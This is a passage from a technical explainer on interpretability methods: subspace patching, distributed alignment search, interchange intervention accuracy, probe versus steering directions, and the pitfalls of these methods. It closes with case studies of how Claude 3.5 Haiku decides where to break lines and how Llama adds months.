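The inputs also need to distinguish between the variables a subspace might hold. With 3 + 5 and 8 + 5, a subspace that held only the sum would also give 13. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate variables and mechanisms, avoids this problem in multiple-choice questions by changing both the position of the right answer and the letters that label the choices. Suppose the original choices are labelled A to D, and the right answer in the counterfactual question is the second choice, labelled X.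 Copying the subspace's value from the counterfactual question into the original should make the model output B if the subspace holds the answer's position, or X if it holds the letter.

A subspace patch can work well in a trained network. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) studied six recurrent networks, which update one state after each input, as they learned to track shuffles of five objects. At one stage of training, the networks could place two of the objects but had to guess among three arrangements of the others. Zhang and Li averaged each network's states for each of the 20 possible pairs of places for those two objects. The averages differed in only three directions in four networks and seven in the other two. In the four networks with three directions, the 20 averages lay close to the corners of a regular dodecahedron.

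They then took two sequences of shuffles, copied the values along these few directions from one run to the other at position 50, and continued with the second sequence's remaining 50 shuffles. The networks' predictions followed the copied pair of places 90.0 to 99.9% of the time, within 2.5 percentage points of the result for copying the whole layer. When they copied everything except those directions, the predictions still followed the original pair 89.1 to 99.9% of the time. Together, these results show that the directions are enough to carry the variable forward and that the rest of the layer has little influence on it.

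### Learning the subspace from the output

Zhang and Li found their subspace by averaging states. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns $R$ from the results of interventions:

1. Write down an algorithm for the task and choose one of its variables, $X$.
2. Choose how many directions the subspace should have, and start with random perpendicular ones.
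3. For many pairs of inputs, patch the subspace and compare the network's output with the output the algorithm gives when $X$ takes its counterfactual value.
4. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to make the predicted outputs more likely, keeping its columns perpendicular and the network's own weights fixed.
5. Test the finished $R$ on new pairs.

If $A(o;\,X \leftarrow X_c)$ is the algorithm's output on the original input $o$ after this change, DAS minimises

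$$-\sum_{(o,\,c)} \log p\big(A(o;\,X \leftarrow X_c)\ \big|\ o,\ h_o \leftarrow h'\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the patched network gives to that output. A probe learns to match the variable's value, whereas DAS learns to make the network behave as though the value had changed.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the full version, which divides the state into one subspace for each variable and a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. The researcher must find the right number of directions for each subspace by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes this step by using a mask that learns the size of each subspace during training.

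The usual score is **interchange intervention accuracy** (IIA), the share of test pairs for which the patched network and the changed algorithm give the same output:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(o,\,c)\in D} \mathbf 1\big[\,N(o;\,h_o \leftarrow h') = A(o;\,X \leftarrow X_c)\,\big]$$

Here $N$ is the network's output, $D$ is the set of test pairs, and the bracket is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. Mueller and colleagues give the example of 17 + 25, where the units produce a carry, and 30 + 47, where they don't. If a subspace holds the carry, patching it from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

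An IIA of 50% can mean very little, because a patch that does nothing can score about that much. Two random additions have the same carry roughly half the time, and for those pairs the predicted answer is the original one. Researchers therefore also need pairs for which the output should change.

Even when IIA is perfect, a subspace may hold the information needed to compute a variable rather than the variable itself. The study that introduced DAS found subspaces with perfect IIA for two yes-or-no variables, whether two inputs were equal and whether one word's meaning implied another's. The subspace for implication consisted of parts that held the words' identities, so later layers could have been computing the relation from them. The subspace for equality did not break down in this way. Researchers have since applied DAS to larger language models, including to study how Llama adds months.

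### Reading and writing directions

The weights of a good probe often point in the wrong direction for steering a network. Suppose a state is (*x* + *n*, *n*), where *n* is noise unrelated to *x*. The best linear probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry removes the noise and leaves exactly *x*. But when *x* rises by 10, the state changes by (10, 0), so the network encodes *x* along (1, 0).

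If the researcher pushes along the probe's weights until its reading rises by 10, the state changes by (5, −5). A later layer that uses only the first entry then receives half the intended change. If *n* has a standard deviation of 1, the second entry also moves by five standard deviations, to a value the network almost never produces. Adding (10, 0) avoids both problems because it changes the state as a real increase of 10 in *x* would.

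In general, if Σ is the covariance matrix of the state's entries, the reading weights *w* and the writing direction *v* are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}(h, x), \qquad v = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(h, x)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)} = \frac{\Sigma\, w}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}$$

An ordinary linear probe estimates *w*, while an encoding probe estimates *v*. These point the same way when the entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but rarely otherwise.

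The subspace patch uses the same $R$ for reading and writing, so it can't be exact in this example. A patch that read with (1, −1) and wrote along (1, 0) would produce the counterfactual *x* with the original noise.

Zhang and Li used the writing direction to test whether three transformers relied on a count. The transformers read strings made up of the symbols *a*, *a*⁻¹, *b* and *b*⁻¹. The net count *X* is the number of *a*s minus the number of *a*⁻¹s so far. Each *b* adds *X* to a total *Z*, each *b*⁻¹ subtracts it, and the models had to predict *Z*.

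If a model uses the count in this way, raising the count's encoded value should raise the predicted *Z* at a *b* and lower it at a *b*⁻¹. A direction that simply raised every prediction would also raise the predicted *Z* at a *b*⁻¹.

Zhang and Li recorded the 256 numbers that the first layer's attention heads produced at position 64 in each of 4,096 strings. They fitted each number as a weighted sum of the net count *X*, two other running totals, the total number of *a* and *a*⁻¹ symbols, and the identity of the current symbol. A fit to the count alone would also pick up the directions of anything correlated with it. The vector of coefficients for *X* estimates how the activations change when the count rises by one.

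Zhang and Li added or subtracted twice this vector on 1,024 new strings. The average predicted *Z* moved in opposite directions at *b* and *b*⁻¹, as expected, and moved less at *a* and *a*⁻¹. When they pushed at two positions in the same string, the combined effect was close to the sum of the separate effects (in one case, −2.77 compared with −2.99). They do not consider this a pure change to the count, because the added vector may also affect other information.

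Changing the state along a fitted direction can also have almost no effect on the output. In another test, they fitted the direction for the amount that the current symbol adds to *Z* in the output of the second layer's MLP. Moving the state along this direction changed a probe's reading by the intended amount, but the model's answer moved by no more than about 0.02% of the required change. Replacing the third layer's attention keys and values at that position, which determine where heads attend and what they copy, produced 64 to 91% of the required change. Those vectors also carry other information, so the result shows where an influence passes through the network but doesn't show that the count alone is responsible.

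Probe weights can sometimes be used to change the encoded value. In the recurrent networks, Zhang and Li used the weights of an ordinary linear classifier to transfer the objects' places from one run to another. When they rescaled every unit to the same variance before training the classifier, it was still accurate, but it could give large weights to units that originally hardly varied and had little effect on the output.

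### States the system never produces

An intervention can push a network into a state that no input would produce, and the network's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. Suppose the network encodes a digit on a circle with a period of 10. Moving the state halfway along the straight line from 2 to 7 puts it at the centre of the circle, which represents no digit. Setting a state to zero can cause the same problem.

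Mueller and colleagues cite this as a reason to patch in values from real inputs, because each component then takes only values that it does produce. A subspace patch weakens this guarantee because it combines parts of two real states, and the system may never produce that combination itself.

Sometimes the researcher can check the combination directly. In the adding network, the patch that replaced 3 with 8 produced the state (8.8, 3.4), exactly the state the unpatched network produces for 8 + 5. In a trained network, the match will not be exact, but a patched state should be about as close to the real states for its new value as those states are to one another.

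Control patches can also test whether an arbitrary disturbance would have the same effect. In two of their recurrent networks, Zhang and Li replaced a layer's state with random numbers of the same overall size, or with the other run's state after shuffling its entries. The predictions then matched the other run only 4 to 6.5% of the time, where chance was 5%, so an arbitrary disturbance could not explain why the real patches worked.

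### Backup components

Ablation can also fail to reveal a component that the network normally uses. Suppose one attention head writes a number to the residual stream, and a later head writes the same number only if it is missing. Removing both heads makes the network answer incorrectly, but removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

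Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the next word should be "Mary". After they removed the attention heads that normally copied the name, other heads did part of the copying instead.

One remedy is to remove components in groups. Another is to remove one component while holding the later ones at their values from the original run. The backup head then can't respond, so the output shows the direct effect of removing that component.

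Patching each connection in a network separately measures its individual effect exactly, but Mueller and colleagues found that this method didn't always identify the best set of connections for a task. They give a similar explanation, suggesting that separate effects may be a poor guide to what happens when several connections change together, although they also had to use fewer examples because the method is slow. A method that considered many connections at once was not the best either.

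### Dormant pathways

In 2023, Makelov, Lange and colleagues described how a subspace patch can succeed at a stage that the network doesn't use. Suppose a number *x* reaches the output by another route, and the state at the stage under study is (*x*, 0). The later layers ignore the first entry and add twice the second entry to the answer. The second entry is always 0 in normal runs, so this stage never affects the output.

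Now suppose the researcher patches along the direction (1, 1)/√2, with *x* = 3 in the original run and *x* = 7 in the counterfactual one:

$$h' = (3,\ 0) + \frac{7-3}{2}\,(1,\ 1) = (5,\ 2), \qquad \text{output} = 3 + 2 \times 2 = 7$$

The patch gives the predicted answer for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is perfect. The first entry supplies the information about *x*, and the second supplies a dormant pathway to the output. DAS could easily find this direction, because it searches for a direction that produces the predicted output.

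Patching the whole state changes it to (7, 0) but leaves the output at 3. If replacing part of a state changes the output but replacing all of it doesn't, the partial patch has probably activated something that is normally inactive.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also argued that the cases found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their patches. The two groups disagree partly about how common the problem is, but comparing part of the state with the whole is worthwhile either way. Zhang and Li's swap between recurrent networks passes this test. It is also less open to Makelov and colleagues' objection because Zhang and Li chose the directions from average states instead of searching for ones that moved the output.

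### Can any network match any algorithm?

DAS assumes that a variable occupies a flat subspace. This would fail for the motor's Gray code. A researcher could use a more flexible map instead, one that bends the space of states before patching and reverses the bending afterwards. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map's complexity, this makes the method meaningless, because almost any network can be matched perfectly to almost any algorithm for the task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

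- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, even if the list is infinite.
- Different inputs always produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state produces each possible output.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

Since each input has its own state, the map can convert that state into the values the algorithm's variables take for that input. After a patch changes those values, the map can convert them into a state that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, so the perfect score gives no information about how the network solves the task.

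Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps could be learned in practice. In one task, a small network received four vectors and had to decide whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. With a linear map, a variable for whether the first two were equal was much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones. With a flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Flexible maps exceeded 80% IIA even on networks with random weights.

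The same result held for language models from the Pythia family, tested on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the first or the second person named was the giver. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learned the task, but flexible maps could still match them to the algorithm. Before any training, the match was perfect for models of every size. These cases don't meet the theorem's last assumption, so the difficulty also arises in practice where the proof doesn't apply.

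For the largest model, with 410 million parameters, a linear map's score followed the model's progress more closely and came near perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues see this as an intuitive reason to favour linear maps but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may learn some of the task.

They recommend linear maps when a researcher has independent reason to think the variable is encoded linearly. Otherwise, the researcher has to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, which is the same unsettled problem as choosing how powerful a probe should be. Testing on new kinds of input helps, since the flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. As with probes, an untrained network is another useful control.

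Even with simple maps, a perfect IIA for one algorithm does not rule out others. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect IIA for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and the network. But Sutter and colleagues cite its finding that several different algorithms can match one network.

### How well current methods locate variables

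Mueller and colleagues compared methods on the same models, tasks and pairs of inputs, using only examples that the model answered correctly. The table lists IIA in percent at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B for four variables: the position and the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, the carry in two-digit addition, and the country a city is in.

| What the patch replaces | Position | Letter | Carry | Country |
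|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace learned by DAS | 91 | 100 | 65 | 64 |
| Selected entries of the state | 73 | 100 | 58 | 59 |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 65 | 99 | 55 | 57 |
| Whole state | 68 | 100 | 45 | 53 |

DAS did best overall, which is unsurprising because it is the only one of these methods that uses the algorithm to help build its directions. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than the state's ordinary entries. The letter is a poor test at the best layer because even replacing the whole state gives the right result. Scores at the best layer also overstate how well every method works. Averaged over layers, DAS fell to 77% for the position and 54% for the carry.

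In a public competition based on the benchmark, one team submitted two nonlinear versions of DAS. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that these versions raised the best score for a city's country in Llama from 64% to 78% and 79%. Citing Sutter and colleagues, they warn that a flexible method may itself learn the variable, and they call for more controls. The team tested only one of the versions on the carry, where it scored 65%, the same as ordinary DAS.

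Mueller and colleagues suggest that Llama may encode the carry nonlinearly or have no carry variable. Yan used probes to read carries from the closely related Llama 3 8B, but a model that adds by rotating numbers around circles does not have to use them.

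## How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line

Gurnee and colleagues combined probes, interventions and dictionary features to trace one decision from a language model's input to its output. Some texts, such as old emails and court rulings, start a new line wherever the next word would go past a fixed width. To continue such a text, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to predict the newline characters as well as the words. The model receives only a list of tokens, so it can't see the edge of the page as a person can, and the text doesn't include the width.

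The main example is a passage about choosing a chemical element, wrapped at 50 characters. Its unfinished last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight remain, so the model should predict a newline, and it did with probability 0.79. When the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

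| Quantity | Value in the example | Where the model encodes it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each token | 6 letters for "called" | The token's starting vector |
| Characters so far in the line | 42 | Every token, from the first layers |
| Line width | About 50 | Newline tokens |
| Characters remaining | 8 | The current token, about a third of the way through the model |
| Length of the next word | 10 | The current token, near the end of the model |

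### From token lengths to a running count

A token's starting vector reflects its length. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a count of the characters since the last newline. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention affected the count four times as much as the MLPs did, so they focused on the heads.

Five attention heads in the first layer produce most of the model's estimate of how many characters the current line contains. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the preceding newline. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. The amount of attention on the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains so far. The head converts this to characters at about four per token, then adjusts the result if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

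Suppose a head attends only to the newline for four tokens and can then reach back over eight more. Near the start of the line, it contributes an estimate of 4 tokens × 4 characters per token = 16 characters. Once the newline is out of reach, the line must contain at least 12 tokens, so the estimate rises to 48. Other heads switch at different points. Together, the five heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

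Each first-layer head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the outputs change at different points, so their sum forms a curve. A single head could not produce this curve because its output is a weighted average of its inputs after a linear map and can't bend more than the inputs do.

### A curved code that a linear probe can read

To find the shape of the code, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 states for each count from 1 to 150. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The first six directions accounted for 95% of the variance among the averages. In the first three, the averages followed a curve that looked like a helix.

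Ten dictionary features cover this curve. Each responds to a range of counts, and usually two are active at once. At the word "called", the active features were one for counts of about 35 to 55 and one for about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count grows, as they do for number-sensitive cells in animals. The features and the curve describe the same code, because the ten features alone reproduce the 150 averages closely, with slight kinks where the curve passes each feature's direction.

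A linear probe also reads the count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, which might suggest that the counts lie on a straight line. But a linear probe uses only one direction and ignores what the states do in all the others. Suppose a state encodes a count *n* on a helix that makes one turn:

$$h_n = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{150},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{150},\ \frac{n}{150}\right)$$

A probe can multiply the third entry by 150 and get *n* exactly, so its R² is 1. But that entry accounts for only about 8% of the state's variance, and the circle accounts for the rest.

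An R² of 0.985 also leaves a typical error of about five characters if the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150. Gurnee and colleagues found the same typical error with logistic probes that had one category per count. "Aluminum" misses the limit by only two characters, so an error of five could easily change the decision. Probes on the next few layers gave sharper responses, which suggests that the model keeps refining the count.

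**Ablation.** To test whether the model uses this curve, the researchers set the count subspace to zero at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a newline, but changed little otherwise. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size. Removing a subspace can also remove other variables that share it, but the small effect on other tokens makes this explanation less likely.

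**Substitution.** They also changed the count at the end of the aluminum passage. If $\mu_n$ is the average state for count *n*, the new state is

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

The substitution replaces a count of 42 with a count of *c* and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. It moves the state from one point on the curve to another, whereas a push along the linear probe's direction could move it off the curve. If the model uses the count, it should treat "aluminum" as fitting on the line when *c* is 40 or less. The researchers made the substitution at three neighbouring layers and also changed the count at the previous token, "also", to keep the two consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace changed whether the model broke the line.

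### Comparing the count with the line width

The model also needs the line width. Newline tokens have their own counting features, which respond to the length of the line that just ended. In the example, the two previous lines have 49 and 47 characters. The next word, "the", did not fit on the first, so these two lines only narrow the limit to between 49 and 52 characters. If the limit is 52, "aluminum" and its full stop would just fit, so it is reasonable for the model to give the newline a probability below 1.

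An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and attends more where their dot product is larger. Some heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare the count in the query with the line width in the newline's key.

In the residual stream, the codes for character count and line width point in rather different directions. Gurnee and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Even for equal counts and widths, the similarity between the probes' directions was only about 0.25. Multiplying the directions by a boundary head's query and key weights raised the similarity to about 1, but each count then matched a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the newline when the line is nearly full. This works for any width because the weights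 shift the whole curve by roughly the same number of characters. A random head in the same layer showed almost no alignment.

#### Why a straight line would not work

If the count and the width were each encoded as a single magnitude, a dot product would multiply them. At a count of 42, the product would be 2,100 for a width of 50 and 4,200 for a width of 100, so the head would attend more to the newline when the line had more room left.

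Now suppose both numbers are angles on a circle with a period of 200, and the head rotates the count forward by 8. For a count *i* and a width *k*, the dot product is

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(i + 8 - k)}{200}$$

At a count of 42 characters, this value is 1 for a line width of 50 and 0 for a line width of 100. It peaks whenever eight characters remain, whatever the width.

A straight line also separates neighbouring numbers poorly. If 150 counts are evenly spaced along a line from zero, the longest vector is 150 times as long as the shortest. Transformers rescale states to a standard size before each layer processes them, which removes much of the difference in length. A curve can keep the vectors at similar lengths and separate them by direction.

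One circle is still too coarse, because counts ten apart have a cosine similarity of 0.95. Adding circles with periods of 100 and about 67 lowers this to 0.78 and brings the total to six dimensions. The similarity falls to −0.33 for counts 50 apart but rises to about 0.02 for counts 70 apart. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing" and found it in the model's actual count vectors.

Ringing results from using few dimensions. With 150 dimensions, each count could resemble only its neighbours and be perpendicular to all the others. The best approximation in fewer dimensions keeps only the strongest waves in that pattern of similarity, and a few waves can't cancel one another everywhere. Circles like these fit Haiku's curve fairly well, explaining at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, even though they can't reproduce the widening ranges at higher counts.

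#### Several heads for one distance

A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space precisely. One head produced similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. A second head's output changed most between 10 and 20 characters and a third's between 5 and 15, so the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes distances that one head's output doesn't. Sets of about three such heads occur in several layers.

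Each head's output lies almost on a line, but together the outputs trace a curve that represents the number of characters remaining. Two dimensions capture 92% of the curve's variance. The researchers repeated their two tests on this smaller subspace. Removing it mainly affected newline prediction, as before, and substituting other distances changed the model's decision in the aluminum passage.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

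The model now has to combine the remaining space with the length of the word it expects. In the attribution graph for the example, two features contribute most to the decision. One promotes the word "aluminum", and the other responds when the end of the line is near. Both feed a feature that raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features suppress the newline when the next word would just fit.

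About 90% of the way through the model, the researchers averaged the states for each number of characters remaining, *r*, and each next-word length, *l*. The two quantities lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curved only slightly. In a simplified version, the state is (*r*, *l*), and the model should break the line when

$$l - r > 0$$

Counting the space and full stop, the state is (8, 10) for "aluminum", so the model should break the line, and (8, 5) for "tin", so the word fits. A straight boundary separates the two cases. If both quantities used the same direction, the state would hold only their sum, and the sum doesn't show which is larger.

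Gurnee and colleagues tested how well a flat boundary of this kind predicted where newlines belonged in real text. Its AUC was 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the error comes from reducing the state to three dimensions, and some from the model's mistakes about the next word.

The model does not appear to check whether each possible next word fits on the line and give the newline the probability of those that don't. When the researchers removed the newlines from a passage, the model's next-token probabilities changed by more than this rule would explain.

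### Disrupting the count with "@@"

An explanation of a mechanism is more convincing if it predicts a surprising mistake. The researchers examined the counting heads on other kinds of text and found that some attended to the characters "@@". In lists of changes to code, these characters can mark a place other than the newline from which to start counting.

The researchers then inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the line. Heads that normally attended from one newline to the previous one now also attended to "@@", and the model no longer reliably predicted the newline. They tried 180 two-character insertions in the same places. Most lowered the newline's probability only moderately, but a few, mostly pairs common in code such as ">>" and "}}", had a large effect. Insertions that drew more attention away from the usual tokens tended to disrupt the newline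 prediction more.

The same insertion also affected the model's answers when it was asked explicitly which of two texts was shorter. This test complements the substitutions because it changes only the input, so the model computes all its own states. However, the inserted symbols might also affect the prediction in other ways, and the link between attention and errors is a correlation.

### Why probes and patches failed at first

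Gurnee and colleagues blame the poor results of their early probes and patches on three gaps in their knowledge:

- **What to look for.** They did not separate the line width from the character count. Some of their probes were for a mixture of the width and the current token's position.
- **Where to look.** They did not expect the model to encode the line width only at newline tokens.
- **What form to expect.** They started with linear regression probes, which can't show that a code is curved.

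The hypothesis came from the attribution graph, in which the strongest attention link connected a feature for a current count of 35 to 50 characters with one for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters. Several counting features were often active at once, which suggested that they covered a continuous curve.

Features alone were confusing too. The researchers found dozens that seemed vaguely related to newlines, but could not tell them apart by reading the texts that activated them. Their roles became clear only when the researchers measured their activity on text wrapped at known widths. Describing the computation as many separate features also made it look more complicated than it was, which Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax. The curves gave a simpler description, but finding them took much more work and depended on the variables being numbers the researchers could measure.

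### What the study leaves unexplained

The trace does not show how the model combines the lengths of several previous lines into one width. The model might use the longest line or an average that gives more weight to recent ones. The researchers also did not study how it handles uncertainty in the count, texts whose width changes, or special cases such as links.

The explanation of the last step is also incomplete. A flat boundary works when the model has one likely next word and that word is a single token. The researchers believe longer words need another mechanism, and they did not examine what happens when several words of different lengths are plausible. To explain how the model chooses the word itself, they relied on features and found no geometric description.

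### Repeating the study in open models

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* looked for the same encoding in models with public weights. The researchers wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the newlines, and trained linear probes for the count at every layer. They knew from the start which variable to probe for, unlike Gurnee and colleagues.

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best layer for the count | R² at that layer | Variance of average states in three directions |
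|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (range for Gemma 3 models) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (range for GPT-2 models) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The stronger models had smooth, helix-like curves, but the details differed from Haiku's. The best layer was never one of the first two, and three directions usually captured most of the variance, compared with six in Haiku.

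A model can also predict line breaks poorly even when a probe can read the count from it. The probe read the count slightly more accurately from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, although the larger model predicted far more newlines correctly. The smaller model may encode the count without comparing it properly with the line width.

These results are harder to interpret because every line had the same width. With a limit of 150, the characters remaining are always 150 minus the count, so a linear probe for one is also a probe for the other. Some of the later layers among those where probes worked best may therefore reflect the remaining space. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the curve completed one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width. Testing text with many widths, as in the original study, would show whether the period depends on the width.

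#### Interventions in Llama

The replication tested only what probes could read. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) added interventions on Llama-3.1-8B. They too found the count most readable at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86 compared with 0.79 in the earlier replication. Removing the three main directions of the curve made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

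The researchers then tested whether a cleaner curve would improve the model's line breaks. On text with widths up to 300 characters, the original model's line breaks were off by 13.5 characters on average. The researchers trained a small set of added weights to move the layer 5 states towards an ideal helix, without training the model on the correct output. This cut the error to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the correct output cut it to 4.6.

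But copying the improved helix from either trained model into the original one reduced the error only to 12.9. Copying activations from later layers recovered much more of the improvement. Ordinary training had also barely changed the helix, with the ideal shape explaining 69% of the variance before and 73% after, compared with 93% after training on the shape itself. The count curve matters for line breaking, but its irregularities don't seem to cause most of the errors.

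Inferring the line width may be a larger source of error than counting the characters in the current line. The original model was wrong by 32.9 characters on average when it had seen only one to three line endings. The width is hardest to infer from so few examples, but counting should be no harder than usual.

#### The same comparison in other tasks

A similar mechanism appears when a model writes a sentence of a requested length. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes three attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that compare the current position with a target length. One responds most strongly early in the sentence, one in the middle and one at the end.

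The target length can be implicit. The researchers gave the model two random strings of equal length and measured where it predicted a third would end. When they replaced the states at the closing marks of the first two strings with states from a prompt with shorter strings, the model usually predicted that the third would end near the shorter length. The closing marks therefore play the same role as newlines in wrapped text. The position and target length lay on matching curves, with the same ringing as in Haiku.

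This is good evidence that the mechanism is not unique to one model or task, but the replication isn't fully independent, because Gurnee and Ameisen worked on both studies. Probes based on the three heads also responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, although the researchers selected these examples by hand.

Other kinds of position give less consistent results. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and numerical size in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They found simple curves when the current token alone determined the value. When the model had to combine information from several positions or work out meaning, the codes had more dimensions or no clear order. Haiku's character count is an exception, since it combines the lengths of many tokens but still lies on a simple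 curve.

For indentation, the Qwen model's attention heads rotated the curves 4 to 10 times as strongly as those of the Gemma models. Qwen's heads mostly kept indentation levels in order, but not numerical sizes. Patching confirmed that the subspaces carried relevant information in every setting, so a model can use a code for an ordered quantity without the neat rotation found in Haiku.

### How the curve forms during training

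Examining a trained model can't establish whether the curve formed before or after the model learned to break lines accurately. Chaudhari trained a small transformer on artificial text with a fixed line width (*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning). The count curve emerged during a rapid change in training, at about the time the model began to predict line breaks accurately.

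Chaudhari repeated the ablation throughout training. Removing the count subspace had no effect at first, but as the curve approached its final shape, the ablation did increasing damage to the model's predictions, especially of line breaks.

The timing fits a process called saddle escape. At a saddle point, the error curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, but the slope is close to zero, so training can be slow until the weights move in a downward direction. Chaudhari found that during the rapid change, the error temporarily curved downwards in one direction, and the changes to the attention weights were concentrated in a few directions. Starting with smaller weights made the transition slower.

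The line width never changed, so this small model did not have to infer it from earlier lines. The experiment therefore shows how a count can form, but not how a model learns to compare that count with a width that varies between texts.

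## How Llama adds months by way of ordinary numbers

Claude 3.5 Haiku compares its character count with the line width by rotating a curve. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months of the year on a circle, but it doesn't seem to add months by rotating the circle.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues traced how the model answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the code changes twice:

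| Stage | Token | Code | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | "August" | Circle of twelve months | August |
| Layer 18 of 32 | Last token | Circles for ordinary numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| From about layers 22 to 25 | Last token | Circle of twelve months | February |

### Rotation or ordinary addition

Rotation would be a natural way to solve the problem. If month *m* lies at an angle of 30*m* degrees, August is at 240 degrees and six months add 180:

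$$240^\circ + 180^\circ = 420^\circ \equiv 60^\circ$$

February is at 60 degrees, so addition on the circle needs no extra step to cross the new year. Small transformers trained only on this kind of wrap-around addition do learn to add angles.

There was also evidence that language models use such circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles for months and weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar sparse-autoencoder features. At the month's token in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they then replaced the point for one month with that for another and set the rest of the state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state. They also found a circle for the answer in Mistral's later layers and suggested that the models might compute it with trigonometry.

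GPT-2 had a clear circle of months but solved only 10 of 144 month-addition problems, compared with 143 for Llama 3 8B. This should have made researchers cautious about assuming that a model with such a circle uses it to add months.

Alternatively, the model could convert August to 8, add 6 and convert 14 back to a month. It would then need its encoding of ordinary numbers, which uses several circles at once.

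Llama's mistakes support this second account. The researchers asked about every month and every offset (the number of months to add) from 1 to 24. The model was right every time the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. If Llama added months by moving around a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. This isn't decisive, because the training text may contain fewer examples that cross the new year.

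### The layer where the inputs combine

To find where the model combines August and six, the researchers used DAS, which learns a subspace from the effects of patching it. They ran DAS separately for each variable at the last token of the prompt. If a subspace holds the month, for example, patching it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

The change came at the MLP of layer 18. The table lists how often patching a subspace of 8 to 16 directions, out of 4,096, had the predicted effect just before and just after the change.

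| Task | Starting value, before | Offset, before | Answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| 24-hour times | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. Plain addition fits the pattern less well because patches could not cleanly separate the two inputs to the addition even before the MLP. The model may already have begun to merge them.

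These scores locate the computation but don't identify it. A subspace that makes the model answer "February" could hold either February or 14.

The researchers therefore used probes to look for the circle of months. They found it consistently across layers at the month's own token. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, even though patches could already control the answer after layer 18.

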